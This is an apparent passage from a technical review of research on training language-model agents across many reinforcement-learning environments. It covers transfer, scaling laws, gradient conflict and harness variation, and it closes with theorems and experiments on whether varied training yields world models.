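| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 | 4.7 |
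| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

All twelve scores outside the training environment are below the starting model's, so the better environments caused less forgetting but did not improve performance elsewhere. Training in a single environment does not always cause such losses, since most of the models that Xi and colleagues trained this way improved slightly on average in the other environments.

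*Paying Less Generalization Tax* measures how much information the agent must process by the length of the state, and planning complexity by the length of an attempt. SciWorld and Sokoban, which rank first and second, score fairly high on both. Realism seems to matter less. ALFWorld resembles SciWorld far more than Sokoban does, but training in ALFWorld reduced success in SciWorld by 8 points, while training in Sokoban reduced it by 5.

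Both measures are crude. In the paper's example of a Sokoban prompt, the positions of the walls, box, target and player take up only about 400 characters. Most of the 3,114 characters therefore seem to be rules, instructions and history, much of which is the same at every step. The planning measure counts every failed attempt as 50 steps. The starting model failed about 82% of the time in SciWorld, so failures account for about 41 of the 43.5 steps, and the measure mostly reflects how often that model fails. The team sampled 128 attempts in each environment, so the gap of 1.5 steps between SciWorld and ALFWorld could also be due to chance.

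A high failure rate may not improve transfer either. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement-learning environments, training only on very difficult problems improves results on similar problems but can limit transfer.

Four environments are too few to tell which property produced the ranking, because they also differ in their actions, feedback and subject matter, and in how much the model learned from them. To check the effect of how much the model learned, the team trained for longer in Sokoban, until success there had risen by 68 points, more than in any of the original runs. The average drop in the other environments grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, the same as for WebShop but still less than for ALFWorld. Some of Sokoban's apparent advantage over WebShop may therefore have come from stopping its training earlier. The ranking also changed when the team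 started from the lightly trained model, which it could not use for SciWorld. ALFWorld then tied with Sokoban for first place, and WebShop came last.

### Adding irrelevant detail

The team then directly added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts, such as mentions of extra household objects in ALFWorld, advertisements in WebShop and rubble outside the room in Sokoban. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

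This raised 11 of the 15 success rates outside the training environment, lowered three and left one unchanged. After training in WebShop, for example, the warmed-up model succeeded in 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks instead of 17.0%. After training in Sokoban, the lightly trained model's success in WebShop was 24.8% instead of 15.0%, but it had been 34.4% at the start. Of the 15 rates with added text, only the 25.8% in ALFWorld was higher than before reinforcement learning. (The paper also reports percentage gains, but those for the lightly trained model do not follow from its own table and formula.)

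*Paying Less Generalization Tax* takes this as causal evidence that richer states help. However, the added text was random, so it contributed noise but little structure. It also changed from one observation to the next, so the agent saw more variation as well as longer states. The agent may simply have learned not to depend on the exact form of its observations. Adding an equally long text that never changes would help separate the effect of length from that of variation. The team also found that too much added text made the training tasks hard to learn.

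Choices unrelated to the environment often mattered more. After training in Sokoban, the lightly trained model's success rate in WebShop fell by 19.4 points, while the warmed-up model's, which had seen WebShop recordings during fine-tuning, fell by only 4.3. This protection did not extend to environments missing from the recordings. After training in WebShop, the warmed-up model's success rate in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the lightly trained model's barely changed.

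Step-by-step reasoning could make an even larger difference. When the warmed-up model trained in ALFWorld without writing out its reasoning, its success rate there still rose by 51 points, but its WebShop success rate fell to 1.0%, compared with 30.5% when it reasoned.

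## Adding environments when training language-model agents

When Xi and colleagues trained language models in one text environment at a time, scores in that environment rose by 15 to 79 points, while the average change in the other four was between −3 and +7 points. The average gain in the other environments was 3.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.4 for the 7-billion-parameter one, so more than doubling the model's size barely improved transfer.

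Transfer depended on what the two environments had in common. After training in SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine, the 7-billion-parameter model's score in WebShop rose from 28.6 to 47.1. The original model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, whereas the trained one searched for the key details. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

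### A second environment, and a fifth

Xi and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model mostly kept what it had learned in the first environment. For example, a model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft, a crafting game, scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than one trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3.

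The model's performance in environments it had not trained in was less stable. Training in TextCraft alone had raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 38.3, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0. The order of training also mattered. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI, with its detailed feedback, is a good, easy environment to start with.

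Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a random mixture of them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants one model to handle five known environments. It doesn't show whether training in five environments prepares a model for a sixth, because no environment was held out for testing.

### From 1 to 256 puzzle generators

*RLVE* has 400 hand-written environments, enough to hold out 50 for testing. Each environment is very simple. A program generates a problem, such as a list to sort or a Sudoku to complete, the model answers once, and another program scores the answer. The researchers trained models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing all the smaller sets, and used the same training setup for every set. All four models, one with 7 billion parameters and three with 1.5 billion, did better in the held-out environments with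 each larger set.

A model may stop learning from an environment that never runs out of problems. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, and if all of them succeed or all of them fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. In an experiment in *RLVE*, a model trained only on easy sorting problems, and the share of problems with mixed results eventually fell to zero. *RLVE* therefore adapts the difficulty of each environment separately. Once at least 90% of the attempts at the hardest current level succeed, it adds a harder level, and it draws problems from the four hardest current levels.

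Harder problems keep a model learning, but training it to sort longer lists still rewards only the skills that sorting requires.

The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 environments, starting from a version that had stopped improving on a collection of 136,000 problems. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continued training on the old problems raised the score by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. Some of this advantage may come from the environments' problems being new to the model, since it had already trained on the old ones at length.

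### Environments, tasks and attempts

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure how much each kind of additional data is worth. They count two environments as different if they differ in the available tools, the form of the state, the effects of actions or how success is checked. In their main experiment, models from the open Qwen3 family solve mathematics problems using Python, and the environments are different versions of the Python tool. Some versions keep variables between calls, others discard them, and some cut off the output after 200 characters.

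If p is the success rate on held-out problems, the loss is L = −ln p. They varied one quantity D at a time and fitted

L(D) = K D^(−α) + L∞,

where L∞ is a loss that more data of this kind can't remove. The rest, K D^(−α), is the reducible loss, and doubling D multiplies it by 2^(−α). The table works this out for the 8-billion model. The last column starts from a success rate of 30% and uses their estimate of 0.10 for L∞.

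| What grows | α | Fall in reducible loss per doubling | Growth needed to halve it | Success after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5.4 times | 39% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times | 36% |
| Attempts at each task in each environment | 0.11 | 7% | about 550 times | 33% |

Every run in the environment series had the same amount of training, about 2 million attempts and 1,000 updates, so each environment in the 256-environment run got one thirty-second of the practice that each got in the 8-environment run. According to He and colleagues, every run used 256,000 task–environment pairs once each, but this can't be right, because 10,240 tasks and 8 environments make only 81,920 pairs. The runs with few environments must have repeated pairs, so they had fewer distinct combinations to learn from as well as fewer environments.

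With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement, so a developer who writes thousands of tasks for a handful of environments may gain little.

Environments ranked above tasks, and tasks above attempts, in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject area that He and colleagues tried. They claim only this order, and don't claim that the exponents themselves will hold elsewhere. However, another of their own experiments makes even the order less certain. To choose settings for the main experiment, they first ran a calibration with the same model on the same kind of problem:

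| What grew eightfold | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Environments, from 64 to 512 | 28.1% | 31.5% |
| Tasks, from about 2,600 to 20,500 | 27.9% | 31.2% |
| Attempts, from 4 to 32 | 28.6% | 31.2% |

The fitted law predicts that eight times as many environments would raise success from 28% to about 55%. The actual gain was 3.4 points, nearly the same as for tasks. The paper doesn't explain why the gain fell short of the prediction. Different settings for the other two quantities are unlikely to be the reason, because cutting them to a quarter in the main experiment lowered the environment exponent only to 0.36. The direction of the result agrees with *RLVE*, but it would be unwise to plan a budget around an exponent of 0.41.

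### New worlds, new structure and new content

The 256 environments in the mathematics experiment are all versions of one Python tool, so 0.41 measures the value of changing how a tool works, not of adding an entirely new setting. In other subject areas, He and colleagues separated these effects. They call a code repository, an app or a website a world, and a change to its tools, feedback or rules a change of structure. They kept the number of environments at 64 and the amount of training fixed, and moved from many versions of one world to fewer versions of each of several worlds. The table gives success rates in per cent.

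| | 1 world, 64 versions | 2 worlds, 32 versions | 4 worlds, 16 versions | 8 worlds, 8 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | 18.0 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 26.1 |
| Using apps | 28.1 | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| Using websites | 24.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 | |

The software tests use repositories that none of the models trained on, and the app tests require at least one unfamiliar app. The website tests use the same five sites as the training tasks, so part of the gain in that row may come from familiarity with those sites. Fitting a power law to these results gives an exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structure. Doubling the number of worlds would cut the reducible loss by 26%, and doubling the number of structures would cut it by 18%. However, the exponent for worlds is fitted to results from at most eight worlds, and going from four to eight added less than a point in both rows that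 include that step.

Changing only the content, such as the random seed, while keeping the tool the same gave an exponent of 0.07, or a 5% fall per doubling. This is consistent with the Procgen results, where adding levels of the same game narrowed the generalisation gap, because a Procgen level is a task. Its closest counterpart here is a new mathematics problem, and the exponent for tasks is 0.26. The seeds were also presumably added to a training set that already contained 10,240 different problems, whereas a Procgen agent with a hundred levels has nothing else to learn from. The Procgen agent also starts from random weights, while a language model can already read the problem before its first attempt.

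New combinations of familiar parts also helped. The environment generators for software, apps and websites have four options for how the agent interacts, four for its tools, three for the form of the feedback and eight for how states and errors work, which makes 384 combinations. Sixteen environments are enough to include every option, and 48 are enough to include every pair of options. In the mathematics experiment, success kept rising well beyond 48 environments, though the gains slowly shrank. Once developers have used all the combinations, they have to design new parts.

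### What an environment costs

He and colleagues spent about $4.10 to generate each environment automatically and $0.18 to generate each task. Under the law, gains depend on proportional growth, so the better purchase depends on how many environments and tasks a developer already has. Doubling 256 environments would cost about $1,050, while doubling 10,240 tasks would cost about $1,840. He and colleagues overlook this when they conclude that tasks are the better purchase wherever structure and tasks have similar exponents. New worlds are likely to be much more expensive, since a repository needs working tests before an agent can train on it.

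Generated data was less useful than original data, and the gap depended on what was generated. In an equal mixture, a generated environment was as useful as 0.71 of an original one, compared with 0.54 for tasks and 0.34 for attempts. Each figure comes from a single generation method. Too much generated data reduced success below the level achieved with the original data alone. Success was 5% lower once generated environments outnumbered original ones by about 9 to 1, or once generated attempts outnumbered original ones by 1.4 to 1. He and colleagues think environments did better because they are programs that have to run, which exposes many errors, whereas a model's own attempts repeat its mistakes.

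### Do larger models gain more from new environments?

In the mathematics experiment, the environment exponent was 0.38 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.41 for the 8-billion one and 0.43 for the 14-billion one. This means each doubling of the number of environments cut reducible loss by 23%, 25% and 26% respectively. Each exponent has a margin of error of 0.03 or 0.04, and the difference between the smallest and largest models' exponents is about as large as its own margin of error. The exponent also rose with model size in the software repair and website experiments, so a small real effect of model size is plausible.

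But the exponents for tasks and attempts rose as well, and the environment exponent is about 1.6 times the task exponent at all three model sizes. If larger models do learn more from additional data, they seem to learn more from every kind. There is no sign that they benefit especially from variety, as AdA's larger network appeared to. AdA's two networks differed more in size than these three models do, and all three are far smaller than the largest current models.

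These exponents describe success on new cases, so they don't show how the generalisation gap changes with model size.

### When more environments do harm

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that adding environments can make a model worse. They collected 200 visual environments, including mazes, card games and graph puzzles, and kept 30 for testing. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on increasingly large sets of the other 170, each containing the previous set. With the total amount of training fixed, performance went up and down as the sets grew.

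With a fixed total number of samples, adding environments leaves fewer for each, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 training samples per environment. The success rate in the 30 held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. In the 20 environments that all the training sets shared, it peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. Those 20 had the same number of samples in every run, so a lack of practice can't explain the drop, and the added environments must have interfered.

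### Redundancy and conflicting gradients

Interference has a fairly simple geometry. The gradient of an environment is the direction in which training there would move the model's weights. Suppose that two environments have gradients of equal length and that each training step follows their average. Progress in the first environment, as a share of what it would be with that environment alone, is then

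(1 + cos θ) / 2,

where θ is the angle between the gradients. If the two environments call for the same changes, the cosine is 1 and nothing is lost. If they have nothing to do with each other, the cosine is 0 and progress halves, because half of the step serves the other environment. At a cosine of −0.6 only a fifth remains, and at −1 the gradients cancel.

Redundant environments use up training on abilities the model is already practising, although they don't cancel each other out. For example, a model trained on forty mazes and one card game will mostly learn to solve mazes.

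Zhu and colleagues designed a selection method around both problems. For each environment, they recorded 40 attempts by two models and had GPT-5 break them down into abilities, such as identifying the target position. The method then builds up a training set one environment at a time. At each step it adds the environment with the highest value of

new abilities covered − similarity to the closest environment already chosen − worst conflict with one already chosen,

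where conflict is the negative part of the cosine between gradients. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 core abilities. The table compares training sets for the 4-billion model by their results in the held-out environments. Single-turn results are success rates in per cent, and multi-turn results are normalised scores.

| Training set | Samples | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
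| None | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 chosen at random within categories | 7,680 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| All 170 | 7,680 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| All 170 | 43,520 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| 30 selected | 7,680 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

The selected set gave the best results with the least training. When the method ignored conflict, it chose 34 environments, and the multi-turn score fell to 6.8, below that of the untrained model. Ignoring redundancy did less damage. Choosing 30 environments with very different written descriptions gave a single-turn rate of 16.3%, worse than choosing at random. A model therefore doesn't necessarily learn different things from environments whose descriptions differ.

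With enough training, though, the full pool came within half a point of the selected set in single-turn environments, so much of the benefit of selection is that it reduces the training needed. The scaling experiment peaked at 60 environments with a held-out success rate of 36.4%, far above the selected set's 21.0%, although Zhu and colleagues say that they used the same held-out environments throughout. The 60 environments had twice as many samples as the selected set, but all 170 had almost six times as many and reached only 20.5%. The two experiments may have calculated success differently, but as reported they don't show that selection works better than stopping at 60 environments.

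With 7,680 samples, training on all 170 environments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's multi-turn score in held-out environments from 11.2 to 12.5, but lowered the smaller model's from 9.5 to 8.3. Both models still did better with the selected set.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree about large sets of environments, but they also differ in what they added and how the models trained:

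| | What the model sees | What a new environment adds | Difficulty | Effect of more environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, mathematics | Text | Another version of the Python tool, for the same problems | Fixed set of tasks | Improvement up to 384 |
| *RLVE* | Text | Another kind of puzzle | Adapts to the model | Improvement up to 256 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pictures | Another kind of puzzle or game | Doesn't adapt in the scaling runs | Improvement up to 60, then decline |

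In the mathematics experiment, every environment trains the model to solve mathematics problems, and the test is more mathematics. The environments therefore have little reason to conflict. The puzzles and games of Zhu and colleagues require many different abilities, so conflict is more likely. But this can't be the full explanation, because the puzzles in *RLVE* are also very different from one another, and 256 of them worked better than 16. (With no set in between, *RLVE* would have missed a peak at 60, but not a decline to below the level at 16.)

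Pictures may explain much of why training on several environments can lower success. Zhu and colleagues made text versions of six environments and compared one model trained on all six with six models trained on one each. Training on the mixture lowered average success by 1.3% in the text versions and by 10.7% in the picture versions, although the rules were the same. Gradients also conflicted more in the picture versions. But almost half of the loss with pictures came from a small Sudoku, where success fell from 72.9% to 59.1%, and results from six environments may not hold for 160.

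Difficulty may matter as well. A model that can't yet read the board will fail every attempt and learn nothing from the environment. Zhu and colleagues tried a training schedule that starts with small boards and written descriptions of the picture, then gradually enlarges the boards and removes the descriptions. With the 30 random environments, this raised the single-turn rate from 17.9% to 18.7% and the multi-turn score from 7.1 to 9.0, but the multi-turn score was still below that of the untrained model. Training on text versions of all 160 environments, with and without such a schedule, would show how much of the decline is due to pictures and how much to difficulty.

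### Varying the software around the agent

A language model interacts with its environment through software called a harness, which supplies instructions, presents tools, passes on observations and controls how much history is kept. A model can overfit to its harness too. By the behavioural measure, changing a tool or observation creates a new environment even if the files and task stay the same. Many of the structural changes in He and colleagues' work are of this kind.

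Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divided a harness into five components and wrote three versions of each, giving 243 possible combinations. They trained models on office-like computer tasks with 18 of these, chosen so that any two versions of different components appear together exactly twice. They trained other models with a single harness for the same number of steps. They then tested the models on new tasks, using either 18 unseen combinations or Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents. The table shows average success rates over three benchmarks, in per cent. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task.

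| Model and algorithm | Unseen combinations: trained on 1 | Trained on 18 | Claude Code: trained on 1 | Trained on 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, GRPO | 31.1 | 40.9 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| 4 billion, PPO | 35.1 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 35.2 |
| 30 billion, GRPO | 39.1 | 44.4 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| 30 billion, PPO | 36.3 | 41.1 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

Training with 18 harnesses helped in every case. The unseen combinations are a fairly mild test, because every component version appeared in training. The gains were about as large on Claude Code, which is outside the set of 243. The smaller model gained more from the additional harnesses with GRPO, while the larger one gained more with PPO.

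The gain was especially clear on JobBench, a benchmark of professional work. After GRPO training through one harness, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 7.2% to 10.2% with the unseen combinations but fell from 6.8% to 5.8% in Claude Code. After training through 18 harnesses, its success rate in Claude Code was 14.8%.

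## Whether rich training produces a model of the world or a set of shortcuts

A model trained in 18 harnesses does better in an unfamiliar one, but its score doesn't show why. It may have learned how such software generally behaves, or it may have picked up habits that happen to work in most harnesses. In reinforcement learning, a world model is anything that predicts what will happen after each possible action. An agent with one can work out what to do when its goal changes, whereas a shortcut works only while the pattern it relies on holds.

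According to one argument, a model trained on enough variety cannot rely on shortcuts. An agent can reach one room in a building by memorising a single route, but if it has to get from any room to any other, with different doors locked each time, it must know how the rooms connect, which is in effect having a map. Two theorems make this argument precise, one for new goals and one for changes in the environment.

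### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem states that an experimenter can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

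|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.7, which the experimenter doesn't know. The agent will press it 100 times and must first bet on one of two outcomes: the lamp lights at most k times, or more than k times. A perfect agent bets on "more than k" when k is 69 and "at most k" when k is 70, so the experimenter can estimate the probability from the point where it switches. An agent with a failure rate of 50% may choose the worse bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. Here, that allows mistakes only when k is between 68 and 71, so even this agent must have a quite precise estimate of the probability.

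The general bound is looser than in this example. For P = 0.7 it allows these errors:

| Subgoals | Failure rate 0% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model, even from an agent that usually fails. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the model of a perfect agent with 101 subgoals may still be off by 0.0045, more than four times P.

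The result does not apply to a short-sighted agent, which cares only about the next state. If the red button is more likely than the blue one to light the lamp, such an agent trying to light it presses red, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Its choice shows which button is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices put no limit on the value of any transition probability.

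They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agent could handle with an average failure rate of 4%. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and to less general agents.

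The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan.

### Changes in the environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem in which the goal stays fixed and the environment changes. The agent makes a single decision that doesn't influence the environment, such as a diagnosis. Experimenters may intervene on any variable, for example by setting it to a fixed value, or apply different interventions with different probabilities. They tell the agent what they have done, and it must decide well without further training.

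Suppose a doctor has to say whether each patient is ill and scores a point for every correct answer. On this ward 20% of patients are ill, which the experimenter doesn't know. The doctor hears that a share q of the patients will be replaced by people who are certainly ill. The best answer changes from "healthy" to "ill" when

q + (1 − q) × 0.2 = 0.5,

which gives q = 0.375. A doctor who switches at 37.5% has therefore revealed the 20%. The experimenter can then announce that everyone has taken a drug against fever and look for the switch again. If it comes at the same point, the doctor is treating the fever as something that doesn't cause the illness.

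The experimenter can repeat this for all the variables to recover the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences the score, including variables the agent never observes. This works for almost all decision problems of this kind, except finely tuned ones in which some influences cancel out. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

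Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. If two variables always change together, an agent planning under fixed rules needs to know only how they behave jointly. But if someone intervenes on one, the agent has to know which causes the other. This supports the case for environment scaling when the rules will change in deployment.

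Both theorems assume a competent agent, so they don't show that varied training will produce one. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Their theorem also excludes decisions that change the environment, which agents make all the time. However, *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the theorem to such decisions.

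### Do many tasks leave only one good representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a related argument about the representations inside networks. A representation turns each input into a vector, with similar vectors for inputs that the network treats as similar. Each task rules out representations that discard information the task needs. If every task ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten tasks would leave about one in a thousand. A larger network can express more representations, so it is more likely to find one that works for every task, and a bias towards simple solutions should keep it from adding unnecessary complexity. Networks trained on enough tasks would then end up with similar representations, whatever their design. Huh and colleagues expect these representations to approach a statistical model of the reality behind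 the data.

They derive this result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. A network that learns to tell which observations occur close together should give observations a and b a similarity of

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

plus a constant. If two events each have a probability of 1% and occur together with a probability of 0.1%, the ratio is 10, whether one counts pictures or descriptions. A vision network and a language network would therefore learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out much of what is in a picture, so this can hold only approximately.

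Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks resembled one another more. They also compared vision models with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then measured the overlap. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 matches out of ten. With 1,024 pictures, chance alone would give an average of 0.1 matches.

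Replies in 2026 narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity measures rise with a network's width even when the networks have nothing in common, and that choosing the best-matching pair of layers raises the scores of deep networks. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure based on shared neighbours.

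However, comparing ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items is a lenient test. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set to 15 million items, and the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In a large one, its nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make for the language model. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share only coarse categories. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours in a larger set lie closer to the original item. Scale can't be the whole explanation, since agreement between models of the same kind persisted when the set grew.

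The models may also share some large-scale structure. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) connected all the items with the shortest possible network of links. More capable models agreed more on which items were linked, but much less on how far apart those items were.

Even strong agreement would be weak evidence of a world model, because two networks can agree by relying on the same shortcut. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar worry about spurious correlations and suggests looking at what a representation does in a task. Convergence may also have a different cause from the one Huh and colleagues propose. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that a simple type of deep linear network always learns the same representation, up to a rotation, when trained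 by stochastic gradient descent. Most of the lowest-loss solutions don't have this property, so the networks agree because of how they are trained rather than for lack of alternatives. The comparison of 78 vision models ranked them by the tasks they could do, which is not the same as varying the tasks they trained on.

### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a network that performs well has recovered the rules behind its data. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gives a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The three training sets contained shortest routes, routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and random walks. For pairs of start and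 destination that weren't in the training data, the models' routes were valid 96–99% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases.

Almost every individual direction was legal too, but legality is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

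They therefore used two stricter tests. The first checks whether the model allows exactly the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination. The second checks whether, when two situations differ, the model correctly identifies which continuations are possible in one but not in the other. They also added detours by sometimes replacing the model's direction with a random legal one.

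| | Shortest routes | Near-shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Weights | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Same situation treated alike | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinguishing continuations recognised | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detour at 1% of steps | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 10% of steps | 8% | 3% | 100% |
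| Valid routes, detour at 50% of steps | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training set have about 38 directions on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about 68% of routes of that length have no detour. The model's success rate was 69%, so it seems to have failed on almost every route with even one detour.

The random-walk model had a larger network and far more training data than the shortest-route model. These differences can't explain all of its advantage, because the near-shortest model was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model, yet did no better than the latter. The random-walk model probably learned more of the map because its routes went everywhere, including places that efficient routes would avoid.

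But even this model treated two routes to the same situation alike only half the time. The test is strict, since a pair of routes fails if the model gives even one continuation a probability above 1% after the first route but not after the second. Scattered errors could therefore cause many failures. To check whether they did, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed one street map from the model's routes and another from correct routes to which they had added errors at the same rate. The second map was much closer to Manhattan's real street map. The model's map contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

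A similar contrast appeared in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games did well on both strict tests and kept making legal moves after forced detours, while one trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed as soon as it was forced into a detour. As in the imitation experiments on Procgen, varied recordings were more useful than expert ones. Language models also had trouble with the strict tests. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people, but when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so this figure is weak evidence of what they can do.

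### Orbits without gravity

The same research group later asked whether a network that learns to predict accurately also learns the laws of physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the positions of planets in new systems.

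They then fine-tuned it on small data sets whose answers depended on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. When it generalised from these few examples, the network often made different predictions for nearly identical states and similar ones for very different states, which it should not have done if it had organised its knowledge around these quantities.

In another test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that fit its predictions. The correct formula is Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but the search returned a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search found Newton's law when they ran it on the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses and distances.

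A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so the network can hardly infer from the orbits the mass it needs to calculate the force. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be inferred from their motion, and again recovered a nonsensical law, so the missing information probably doesn't explain the failure.

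More plausibly, the network could predict the orbits without learning about forces. The simulation ignores the pull of planets on one another, so every orbit is an ellipse, and a network can predict positions by continuing the ellipse. Adding solar systems of this kind does not require it to learn anything else. The network's design also matters. In earlier work that Vafa and colleagues cite, a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up the transformer's failure by examining how such inductive biases guide what it learns.

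Networks trained on Othello took a similar shortcut. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks tended to treat positions with the same legal moves as the same, and their training had required little more than knowing those moves. This was a disadvantage, because networks that tracked the board better also learned new tasks about it better.

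### Why both can be true

The theorems and the experiments don't contradict each other. In Manhattan, a turn always leads to the same corner, so P is either 0 or 1 and the error bound of Richens and colleagues is zero. An agent that had some chance of reaching every achievable goal with two subgoals would therefore have to encode every street. The taxi models don't meet this condition. They accept only one kind of goal, a destination, and two of them were trained on routes that never included a recovery from a wrong turn. The theorem also implies that an agent without an accurate map must fail at some goals, and the detours exposed failures of roughly this kind. The random-walk model, which was trained on a wider range of situations, had a better map and handled more detours.

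The orbit network is further from the theorems because it doesn't act. Whether it has a world model also depends on the definition. By the definition in reinforcement learning, a network that predicts the next position almost perfectly has a good model of planetary motion. Vafa and colleagues also require that the quantities in Newton's laws shape what the network learns next. An agent that had to steer spacecraft of different masses between the planets would probably need something closer to those laws, since it couldn't predict the effect of firing an engine from the planets' elliptical orbits alone.

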